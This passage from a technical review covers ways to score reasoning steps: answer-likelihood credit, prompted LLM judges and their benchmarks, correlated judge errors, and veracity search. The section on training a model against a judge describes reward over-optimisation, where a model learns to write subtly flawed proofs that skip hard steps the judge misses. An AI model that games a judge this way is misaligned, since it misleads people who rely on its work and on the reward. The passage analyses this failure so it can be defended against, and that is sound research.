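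The false statement about 3 makes the right answer almost certain, since any number above 3 that is divisible by 3 is not prime. The sound but unfinished rationale makes the right answer less likely than it is with no rationale, because ruling out small divisors is evidence that a number is prime. Once complete, the sound rationale scores only slightly higher than the false one.

A better scorer would not fix this, because even a perfect reasoner would answer "No" if it accepted the false step. The scorer could learn to distrust rationales with false steps, but the reward measures only how likely the answer is.

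### Crediting parts of a rationale

Some methods apply the same idea to each part of a rationale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, cut a rationale into segments at places where the model is unsure of the next token. They measure the probability of the right answer after each segment, and credit segment k with the change:

ΔCₖ = p(Y | X, z₁ … zₖ) − p(Y | X, z₁ … zₖ₋₁)

For the question about 91, the false step gets +0.37, the valid test of small divisors gets −0.25, and the factorisation gets +0.64. These changes add up to the total rise in the answer's probability, so the method divides the whole rationale's reward among its segments.

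In training, Wang and colleagues add 1.2 times this change to the usual credit for a right or wrong final answer. If half of the sampled responses are right, each right response gets a usual credit of 0.5. The false step then gets 0.5 + 1.2 · 0.37 = 0.94, almost five times as much as the sound test of divisors, which gets 0.5 − 1.2 · 0.25 = 0.20.

These scores measure how much a step changes the likelihood of the right answer if the model answers immediately. They don't measure whether the step is correct, or how likely the model is to succeed if it keeps reasoning. For example, a model that has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors may well try 7 next and find that it works, so its chance of eventual success can be high even when it is unlikely to give the right answer, "No", immediately. *PRInTS* (2025) samples continuations to measure how much a step changes the probability of eventual success,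 which judges unfinished reasoning more fairly but takes much more computation.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their segment scores agree with human step labels, using six responses to each of 100 questions from PRM800K, a large collection of such labels. They left out steps labelled neutral. The F1 score, which combines the share of steps judged correct that are labelled correct with the share of correct steps found, was between 0.75 and 0.80 for five scoring models. However, F1 depends on how common correct steps are. If two thirds of the steps were correct, calling every step correct would also give 0.80. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline, so the figures are weak evidence that the scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

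The training results suggest that segment credit is useful but not sufficient on its own. On MATH, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 68.8% accuracy with credit for final answers alone, 50.1% with segment credit alone and 72.0% with both. Across four math benchmarks, adding segment credit raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 43.6% for this model and from 51.2% to 52.3% for one with 7 billion parameters. Responses also became 11% to 14% shorter, as expected if segments that add nothing earn no extra credit.

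Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, go down to single tokens. They compare how likely each token of the rationale is with the right answer in the prompt and without it. Bayes' rule explains why this is related to the segment scores:

p(Y | X, z₁ … zₖ) / p(Y | X, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = p(zₖ | X, Y, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) / p(zₖ | X, z₁ … zₖ₋₁)

If knowing the answer makes a step five times as likely, the step makes the answer five times as likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) derives the same relation for questions that a program asks its user. In *GeneralThinker* the relation is only approximate, because the two probabilities come from different versions of the model. Adding the token scores to a log-probability reward raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, though more than half of the gain came from one benchmark.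 Because of this relation, token scores have the same problem with false steps. For example, "91 is divisible by 3" becomes more likely when the prompt contains the answer "No".

Rises in answer likelihood are better suited to software agents that search for information, because a search is meant to find text that makes the right answer easier to give. *IG-Search* (2026) scores a search by comparing the answer's likelihood given the retrieved documents with its likelihood given random ones. *A²TGPO* (2026) credits each turn of an agent's work with the change in the answer's probability under the model being trained. *CIGPO* (2026) measures this change with a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot raise the score just by changing the model that computes it. A document that gives the right answer for a false reason would still earn full credit.

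## Asking a prompted model for a verdict, and the limits of prompting

The answer-likelihood reward requires a known right answer and can favour a false step that points towards that answer. Asking a prompted judge whether the step is correct is more direct and needs no reference answer. Judges have improved a lot since 2024, mainly because newer models reason at length before they give a verdict. Their verdicts still depend on how the prompt frames the question and on which errors the judge can recognise.

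### Scoring the verdict instead of the step

A likelihood score and a verdict come from the probabilities of different tokens. For the likelihood of step 2 here, they are the tokens of the last line:

```
Question: 9 + 4 − 8 = ?
Step 1: 9 + 4 = 13
Step 2: 13 + 8 = 21
```

For a verdict, the program adds a question about the step and reads off the probabilities of the possible answers to it:

```
Question: 9 + 4 − 8 = ?
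Step 1: 9 + 4 = 13
Step 2: 13 + 8 = 21
Is step 2 correct? Answer yes or no:
```

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.18 and "no" 0.62, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens, such as a line break. A common score keeps only the two labels and rescales them:

p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)] = 0.18 / 0.80 = 0.225

The step's own probability no longer enters the score, so a correct step with unusual wording can get a high probability of "yes", and a long step is not penalized for its length. However, a model may be biased towards "yes" whatever the step, so 0.5 is not always the best cut-off. Some models also split "incorrect" into two tokens, which makes its probability hard to compare with that of "correct". Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, avoid this by adding two new tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for each label, and training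 the model to predict them.

A bare verdict leaves the model no room to work anything out, because it must answer with its next token. Demonstrations with written critiques change this:

```
Question: 7 − 2 + 5 = ?
Step 1: 7 − 2 = 5
Step 2: 5 − 5 = 0
Critique of step 2: 5 − 5 is 0, but the question adds 5 here.
Correct: no

Question: 9 + 4 − 8 = ?
Step 1: 9 + 4 = 13
Step 2: 13 + 8 = 21
Critique of step 2:
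```

The demonstration shows that a true equation can be a wrong step, and it leads the model to write a critique before its verdict. Recent models do this without demonstrations if the prompt asks for it:

```
Question: 9 + 4 − 8 = ?
Step 1: 9 + 4 = 13
Step 2: 13 + 8 = 21
Check the steps in order and explain what you find. Then give
the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.
```

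A written critique also changes what the verdict's probability means. If c is the critique, the probability of a "yes" is an average over all the critiques the model might write:

p(yes | X, Z) = Σ_c p(c | X, Z) · p(yes | X, Z, c)

Once the model has written "the question subtracts 8", a "no" verdict is almost certain. The probability of that last token then mostly reflects whether the verdict agrees with the critique, and is little evidence that the critique is right. To measure the model's remaining uncertainty, a program can sample several critiques and use the fraction that end in "yes" as the score. If six of eight end in "no", the score is 0.25, though it may not be calibrated.

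Even very short intermediate judgements can help. Pala and colleagues trained a model that first labels a step for mathematical errors and for conflicts with earlier steps, then uses those labels to judge whether the step is correct. On PRMBench, a test with more than 83,000 labelled steps, it scored 67.7, compared with 64.9 for a version that made all of these judgements at once.

### ProcessBench

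For *ProcessBench*, the best-known test of step judges, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (December 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution with the help of a reference solution. Three experts had to agree on the first wrong step, or agree that there was none. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because five annotators could not reach such agreement, so the test leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

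The judge has to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if all steps are correct. Let a be the share of flawed solutions where it names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On the hardest problems, Llama-3.3-70B located the faulty step in 28.2% of flawed solutions and passed 90.5% of sound ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which is low if either share is low, so a judge that passes every solution scores zero. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score was 43.0, while the ordinary average would be 59.4.

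| Judge | Grade-school problems | Hardest problems | Average over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Math-Shepherd-7B is a process reward model, and the others are prompted judges. The two best judges were early reasoning models, which were trained to write long chains of thought before answering. One test solution, which uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), shows why this helps. After expressing doubt about the identity, QwQ-32B-Preview tried it with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the step containing the error.

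Newer models find errors in these solutions easily. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) took the majority vote of eight verdicts from the open model gpt-oss-120b. The vote was exactly right, including the position of any error, for 84.7% of the solutions. Most reasoning models had F1 scores above 90 when judging only whether a solution contained an error. Wu and colleagues define F1 differently, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. They consider the test close to saturated because its solutions come from models that did not reason at length and made more elementary mistakes.

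*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares judges on ProcessBench, and o1-mini still has the highest score, 87.9. The paper's own trained judge, which has 14 billion parameters, scores 75.8. The comparison includes no commercial model newer than o1-mini, so it doesn't show whether judges have improved since 2024. Researchers who test the strongest judges have mostly moved to harder material.

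### Harder tests

Wu and colleagues built a test of 2,200 solutions by stronger models, also labeled by experts. gpt-oss-120b was exactly right on only 57.9% of them, 27 points lower than on ProcessBench.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, used 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling them. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, relies on an earlier mistake or invokes a result without enough justification. The table uses the same kind of F1 score as ProcessBench:

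| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The last row shows a process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 on the same task. The weak judges failed because they accepted nearly every step as correct.

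Finding the first wrong step is harder than labelling every step, partly because a single wrong label can misplace the first error. Suppose a solution has ten steps and goes wrong at the fourth, so steps 4 to 10 all count as wrong. A judge that marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong labels nine of the ten steps correctly but still gets the first error wrong.

Tests from 2026 also check the judge's reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), judges assess 888 proofs of university-level theorems, written by models and labelled by experts. A second model compares each judge's explanation with the expert's, and a correct rejection counts only if the explanation matches. These are results for some of the strongest judges:

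| Judge | F1, verdict only | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason (%) | F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 94.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 93.8 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

Most of these judges still accept too many flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all for conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. The scores probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller judge had given inconsistent verdicts.

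Judges also lose accuracy on more formal material when they must give reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests whether models can tell if proofs made of small rewriting steps are correct. Gemini 3.1 gave the right verdict 98% of the time. When models also had to explain why each step was valid, accuracy fell by 15 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for Gemini 3 and 25 for Claude Opus 4.5. A correct verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model checked the proof.

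Outside mathematics, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the same idea to software agents. It compares a judge's label for each action with a human label, and separately counts how often the judge finds the first wrong action.

### The effect of the prompt

Demonstrations can make a judge better or worse. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM-540B four to six solved examples per task. Accuracy varied substantially when they changed the rationales but kept the same questions and answers. On three tasks, including judging whether one sentence implies another, human-written rationales gave worse results than no rationales. The model's own rationales often worked better than the human-written ones.

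Those were short classification tasks, where the answer may need little reasoning. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide when they trained a small model on examples with and without rationales. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on each of four mathematical tasks. Judging a step in a calculation resembles the mathematical tasks, so critiques should usually help there. A bad critique could still lead the model to apply the wrong standard, such as treating every missing justification as an error.

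The order and balance of the examples also matter. Wang and colleagues build on earlier findings that accuracy changes when the same examples are reordered. Models also tend to repeat earlier text, which Yan and colleagues measured with "Answer is A". If most demonstrations end in "no", this tendency would favour "no" for the next step. Kong and colleagues saw a comparable effect in training. When they trained their judge on more expert-labelled proofs, most of them flawed, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. Adding correct proofs raised the share to 81.4%.

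Current judges need no demonstrations, but the wording of the instructions still matters a lot. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared three published prompts on olympiad proofs: one with few instructions, one that demanded strict step-by-step checking, and one with a marking scheme. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, averaged over correct and flawed proofs, because the model rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. The results from *GPRM* fit this explanation, since letting that judge also see the later steps reduced the share of cases where it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%.

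Step-by-step checking can also help. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first wrong step with asking for a label on every step and taking the first "no". Labelling every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker model, from 45.2 to 33.6. The best prompt depends on the model, so choosing it requires some labelled examples.

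An obvious remedy is to ask several times and combine the verdicts, but how much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a judge detects a certain error in 30% of its attempts. In eight independent attempts, a majority detects it only about 6% of the time, so majority voting makes the judge worse. Rejecting the solution after a single objection catches the error 94% of the time, but also causes more false alarms. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false objection, this rule rejects a third of all correct solutions.

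Repeated verdicts from the same model are far from independent. When Kong and colleagues required all eight attempts to accept a proof, their trained judge rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs instead of 77.0%, and accepted 79.4% of valid ones instead of 81.4%. Both changes are much smaller than independence would imply, which suggests that the model mostly repeats its verdict. Pandit and colleagues likewise found that majority votes over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20b barely improved its step labels. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

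Varying the prompt produces more useful disagreement. Naik and colleagues combined twelve calls to the same model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with prompts for specific checks, such as whether the proof applies its theorems properly. They accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. On one set of proofs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as that of much larger models. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs agreed also rose, from 76.8% to 92.0%.

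Stronger models and longer reasoning have made verdicts more repeatable. But the prompt still affects them, since Naik and colleagues observed the largest loss in GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A model that has learned "−3² = 9" from its training text may write that step and, when asked to judge it, recalculate and get 9 again. Naik and colleagues found this pattern in the explanations judges gave for wrong verdicts. Some judges repeated the proof's faulty reasoning word for word and approved it. Others invented the justification that the proof lacked and did not report the gap.

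Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how this affects the use of judges with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They imagine a program that samples answers until the judge accepts one. After many attempts, the accuracy of this program approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit of using the judge is therefore

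gain = precision − accuracy without the judge

For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 54% of all answers are right and accepted, and 12% are wrong and accepted. The precision is 54/66, or 82%, which is 22 points above the model's accuracy. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model and accepts 80% of its wrong answers, the precision is 63%, a gain of 3 points.

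Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged answers from other models in its family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Training models in long reasoning made their self-judging less useful. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while writing, so a second check finds little. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this explanation is right, the remaining errors are ones that the model's own checking tends to miss.

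Shared errors may account for less of the problem than they appear to. A judge that accepts many wrong answers may simply be lenient, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out, or the errors may be hard for any judge to catch. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's trouble with its own errors may not be a blind spot specific to Gemini. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found more generally that stronger models make errors that are harder for judges to detect.

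A judge from another provider may therefore help less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses, and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds of judge also made many of the same errors, even at high reasoning effort, though some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

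*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. But low overlap does not rule out correlation. If two judges each err on 10% of items independently, they share only about 5% of the items that at least one of them gets wrong, so an overlap of 16% would be three times what chance predicts. Even then, when one judge was wrong, the other would usually be right, so a second judge can be worth adding even if the two judges' errors are correlated.

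### What a prompt cannot teach

In judging, as in likelihood scoring, demonstrations convey the task but add little knowledge. This matters less if the model already has the knowledge and only fails to apply it. To find out how often this happens, Naik and colleagues had a programming agent search for prompts that would make gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model caught 108 with the best single prompt and nearly all of them with twelve prompts together. Under one of the most effective prompts, the model repairs the proof, then rejects it if the repair was substantial. This uses judges' habit of filling gaps, which otherwise leads them to accept bad proofs.

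This is good evidence that prompts can bring out ability a judge does not normally use, but weaker evidence about ordinary judging. The agent refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and some of the prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The set of prompts also transferred unevenly, finding 137 of the errors with gpt-oss-20b but only 90 with Qwen3.5-35B.

On unfamiliar material, a prompted model's judgments are limited by what it knows. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested 21 difficult proofs. Plain prompting was enough to find the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. The paper attributes the remaining difficulty to new mathematics that models do not know well, where they may accept false arguments written in formal language. Its method treats each step as unverified until the judging model has derived it in detail.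 This rejects steps that only sound right, but it also rejects valid steps that the model cannot derive. The method failed to verify three of the valid proofs.

Information about the particular problem helps more than general examples of judging. Wu and colleagues found that adding the right final answer to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the harder solutions from 56.9% to 67.0%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 57.9% to 61.0%. It did not improve either model's accuracy on ProcessBench, presumably because they could already solve most of the problems. A physics study by Yeadon and colleagues showed that the final answer also doesn't help with false steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

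Models also have trouble noticing missing steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered sound chains of reasoning in three ways and asked models to find the flaw. Depending on the model, they detected 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented facts, but only 30–68% of omissions. A judge can see a contradiction in the text, but has to know what should have been there to notice an omission.

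Reasoning models have eased this limit considerably because they can work out much of what a prompt does not supply, though not facts that they don't know and cannot derive. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b's score on step labels rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort, with no other change.

### Training a model against a judge

A judge that is good enough to rank finished solutions may not be good enough to serve as a reward, because training increases whatever the judge scores highly, including any errors it misses. In a hypothetical example, a model answering a hard question writes sound solutions 10% of the time, subtly flawed ones 10% of the time and obviously flawed ones 80% of the time. The judge gives these an average score of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. The subtly flawed solutions score slightly higher than the sound ones because they skip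 a difficult step that could lower the score.

If training maximises the reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and thus stronger optimisation.

| | Before training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
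| Sound solutions | 10% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Subtly flawed | 10% | 73% | 99.3% |
| Obviously flawed | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score from the judge | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moderate training nearly triples the share of sound solutions. Stronger training almost eliminates them, while the judge's average score keeps rising. Hu and colleagues found the same over-optimisation when using a likelihood reward, but the text produced here would be more convincing than a copied sum.

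Such training could reward a model for leaving out the hardest part of a proof, because judges detect omissions less often than contradictions and some supply the missing arguments themselves. A better judge would leave fewer such opportunities, but a model that writes better proofs also makes errors that are harder to detect, so improving both does not clearly reduce the risk.

The main defence is to give the judge a reference to compare the text with. Kong and colleagues trained their proof checker this way, using a prompted model to score each of the checker's explanations against an expert's annotation of the same proof. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the F1 score for the checker's verdicts rose from 61.5 to 69.0, compared with 66.4 when training rewarded only the right verdict. The F1 scores were measured against experts' labels, so the improvement does not depend on the prompted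 model's judgement. However, the method needs expert annotations for every training example, which removes much of the appeal of prompting.

Independent labels are also needed to notice the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluating a model with the same family of judges that supplied its training reward is circular. In the example above, the judge would rate the worst model highest.

### What self-judging can add

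Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training a model on its own verdicts can work, even though it creates no new information, because a model may be able to recognise a good response that it rarely writes. In theory, the gap between what a model can recognise and what it usually writes can be very large. Finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known, while computing the likelihood of a given response is easy.

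Huang and colleagues use the word "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards responses to which it gives a high score itself. The score can be a verdict, a measure of confidence or a likelihood. If it is the log-likelihood, the formula for π above becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Power sampling targets this distribution, with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives α = 4. Training on self-assigned likelihoods therefore has the same limits as power sampling.

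How much sharpening can improve a model depends first on the responses the model already writes. In the simplest version, the model samples several responses per question, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on it. If a good response has a probability of 0.001, fifty samples contain one only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that this version is close to the best possible when the model gives good responses enough probability. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement, but because it searches for high scores, it may also find more wrong responses that the judge accepts.

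The judge's precision is the other limit. If 30% of a model's solutions are sound, 50% contain errors it can recognise and 20% contain errors it cannot, then removing every solution with a recognisable error leaves a set in which 60% are sound, and drawing more samples does not raise that share.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether judging steps is easier than writing them. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. For most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that judging is easier. However, a model that accepted every step would have equal shares, so a higher share for judging shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

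Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and judged proofs, using 31 advanced problems. Skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to the overall judging score, with a rank correlation of 0.21, but much more closely related to rejecting invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.78. The overall correlation was weak because some of the better proof writers, like GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs.

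GPT-5.5's results also show that avoiding an error and detecting it are different skills. On the main set of problems, invalid reasoning was the main fault in 26 of its 94 failed proofs. As a judge, it accepted 112 invalid proofs by various models, and 74 of those contained invalid reasoning. Its improvement at writing proofs has therefore not brought a matching improvement at detecting invalid reasoning, where judges are weakest. A model that trains on its own verdicts would keep many faulty arguments of a kind it rarely writes itself.

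## Inferring the verdicts on all steps together

A prompted judge that gives its verdicts one after another cannot go back and change an early one. A program can avoid this by writing out many complete sets of verdicts itself, computing how likely each is under the model, and keeping the most likely set. The hope is that the model assigns a high likelihood to a good set of verdicts even when it would not generate that set if prompted.

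*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called veracity search, which needs the right final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses a related idea to train a judge without answers or step labels.

### Labels as hidden variables

In veracity search, each step has a hidden label, true or false. Hu and colleagues treated the whole rationale as hidden, whereas Kim and colleagues keep the rationale fixed and infer only the labels. Let V be a labelling, which is one label for every step. Its score is its likelihood together with the right answer Y:

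R(V) = p(V, Y | X, Z) = p(V | X, Z) · p(Y | X, Z, V)

The first factor is the probability of the labels given the question and the rationale. The second is the probability of the right answer given the question, the rationale and the labels. For example, if the right answer is that Max is blue but the rationale concludes that he is not, labelling that conclusion false makes the right answer more probable.

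Dividing R(V) by its sum over all labellings would give the probability of each labelling given the right answer. But for N steps that sum has 2^N terms, which is 8 for three steps, 8,192 for thirteen and over a billion for thirty.

Veracity search puts the right answer after the labels. Putting the answer in the prompt and asking for the labels would be simpler, and it would rank labellings in the same order as R(V) if the model's probabilities were fully consistent. In practice, the probabilities depend on the order of the text, so the two methods can rank labellings differently.

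### The search on a three-step example

Suppose a question states that Max is a jompus, that every jompus is a tumpus and that every tumpus is blue. It then asks whether Max is blue. A rationale for it contains two errors:

1. Max is a jompus.
2. Max is not a tumpus.
3. Max is not blue.

The correct labelling is true, false, false, or TFF for short. The table gives invented probabilities for all eight labellings:

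| Labelling | Probability of the labels | Probability of the right answer after them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| TTF | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| TFT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| TFF | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| FTT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| FTF | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| FFT | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| FFF | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

Judged by the labels alone, TTT is the likeliest. The right answer is improbable after TTT, however, so TFF gets the highest score.

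The program first labels the steps greedily. It puts only the first step in the text, tries each label followed by the right answer, and keeps the more likely label. It then adds the second step and does the same, and so on. Suppose this gives TTF, and the label for step 2, which the program chose before step 3 was in the text, is wrong.

Next, the program repeatedly picks a step at random and flips its label. It accepts the new labelling V′ with probability

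min(1, [R(V′) / R(V)]^β)

where β is 1 divided by a temperature. The sum over all labellings would appear in both scores, so it cancels.

- Flipping step 2 changes TTF to TFF. The ratio is 0.135/0.070 = 1.9, so the program always accepts.
- Flipping step 1 then changes TFF to FFF, with a ratio of 0.59. The program accepts this worse labelling 77% of the time at a temperature of 2, but only 0.5% of the time at 0.1.

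The search accepts some worse labellings so that it can escape from a labelling that no single flip can improve. The temperature falls during the search so that the search settles on a good labelling. When Kim and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.1 throughout, the search got stuck.

The main experiments use 200 flips, which is pointless when there are only eight possible labellings but is a small fraction of 8,192. Each flip requires less compute because the model only has to read text, not write it. With a 4-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, 100 flips for an 11-step rationale took about 13 seconds.

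### Agreement with the true labels

Kim and colleagues mostly corrupted correct rationales so that they would know where the errors were. They negated each statement with probability one half in ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories such as jompuses, and in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. In GSM8K they altered numbers, for example by doubling them or adding 1, until half of the statements were wrong.

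They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3. Every method had the same five demonstrations, and the prompted judges also saw the right answer. The table gives the share of labels that Qwen3-8B got right:

| Method | ProntoQA | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, one label at a time | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.509 |
| Prompted, all labels at once | 0.683 | 0.650 | 0.534 |
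| Majority vote over 50 such labellings | 0.692 | 0.654 | 0.533 |
| Prompted, with an explanation first | 0.384 | 0.695 | 0.590 |
| Veracity search | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.931 |

About half the steps are wrong, so calling every step correct would score about 0.5. The prompted judges are therefore weak baselines, and on ProntoQA the one that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict does worse than chance. Veracity search scored highest with all four models on all three datasets, but with Qwen3-8B its lead over the best prompted judge was 25 points on ProntoQA and less than 6 on GSM8K.

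Kim and colleagues also checked directly whether better labellings have higher scores. They scored all 128 possible labellings of each rationale in a set of seven-step rationales. The correlation between a labelling's score and its share of correct labels averaged 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the model and the dataset (ProntoQA or CommonsenseQA).

Zenn and Geiping found no such consistent relationship between likelihood and correctness when they compared different responses to the same question. One likely reason for the difference is that all labellings of a rationale have the same length and format, so the effects of length and wording that distort the likelihood of a rationale mostly cancel out.

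### Corrupted steps are easy to spot

The ProntoQA results are hard to interpret because negating a statement usually adds the word "not". Kim and colleagues print three corrupted ProntoQA rationales with a total of 33 steps. A rule that marks every step containing "not" as false would label 31 of the 33 correctly, while veracity search got 29. In the first rationale, the search gives the same labels as the rule would, including the rule's two mistakes. The CommonsenseQA examples have the same problem, and some of their corrupted steps begin with "Not true:" or "Incorrect:".

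This means a method could score 0.945 without following the logic, but it does not prove that the search relies on the word. The prompted judges saw the same text and did not benefit as much. The altered numbers in GSM8K contain no such clue, and the gain is smallest on that dataset.

The GSM8K labels have a different weakness. In one example, a corrupted rationale says that 10 eggs remain after breakfast and baking, and then that 9 eggs are left to sell. The second step is labeled correct because it matches the original rationale, even though it does not follow from the first. A judge that applies the usual definition of step correctness would be marked wrong on this step.

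A smaller test with natural errors is more reassuring. Qwen3-4B wrote its own rationales, and GPT-4.1 labelled the steps. Veracity search agreed with 92% of these labels on ProntoQA and 86% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 74% and 59% for a prompted judge. It matched GPT-4.1 on every step in 50% of the ProntoQA rationales and 59% of the CommonsenseQA rationales, while the prompted judge did so in none. The test included no mathematics, and Kim and colleagues do not say how many of the steps were correct, so it is unclear how well a judge that accepts every step would have scored.

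Like the answer-likelihood reward, the score can also be higher when a false step is accepted, because the step makes the right answer more likely. In the example about whether 91 is prime, the false step "91 is divisible by 3" raised the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.97. If labelling the step false returns that probability to 0.60, the answer factor is 1.6 times as large for the label "true" as for "false". The search then finds the error only if the model gives the label "false" more than 1.6 times the probability it gives "true".

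### A trained version that does not need the answer

Veracity search is of little use on new questions because it needs the right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore used its labels to train a model that sees only the question and the rationale and gives its verdicts in one go. This method, which they call amortised veracity inference, needs answers only to produce the training labels.

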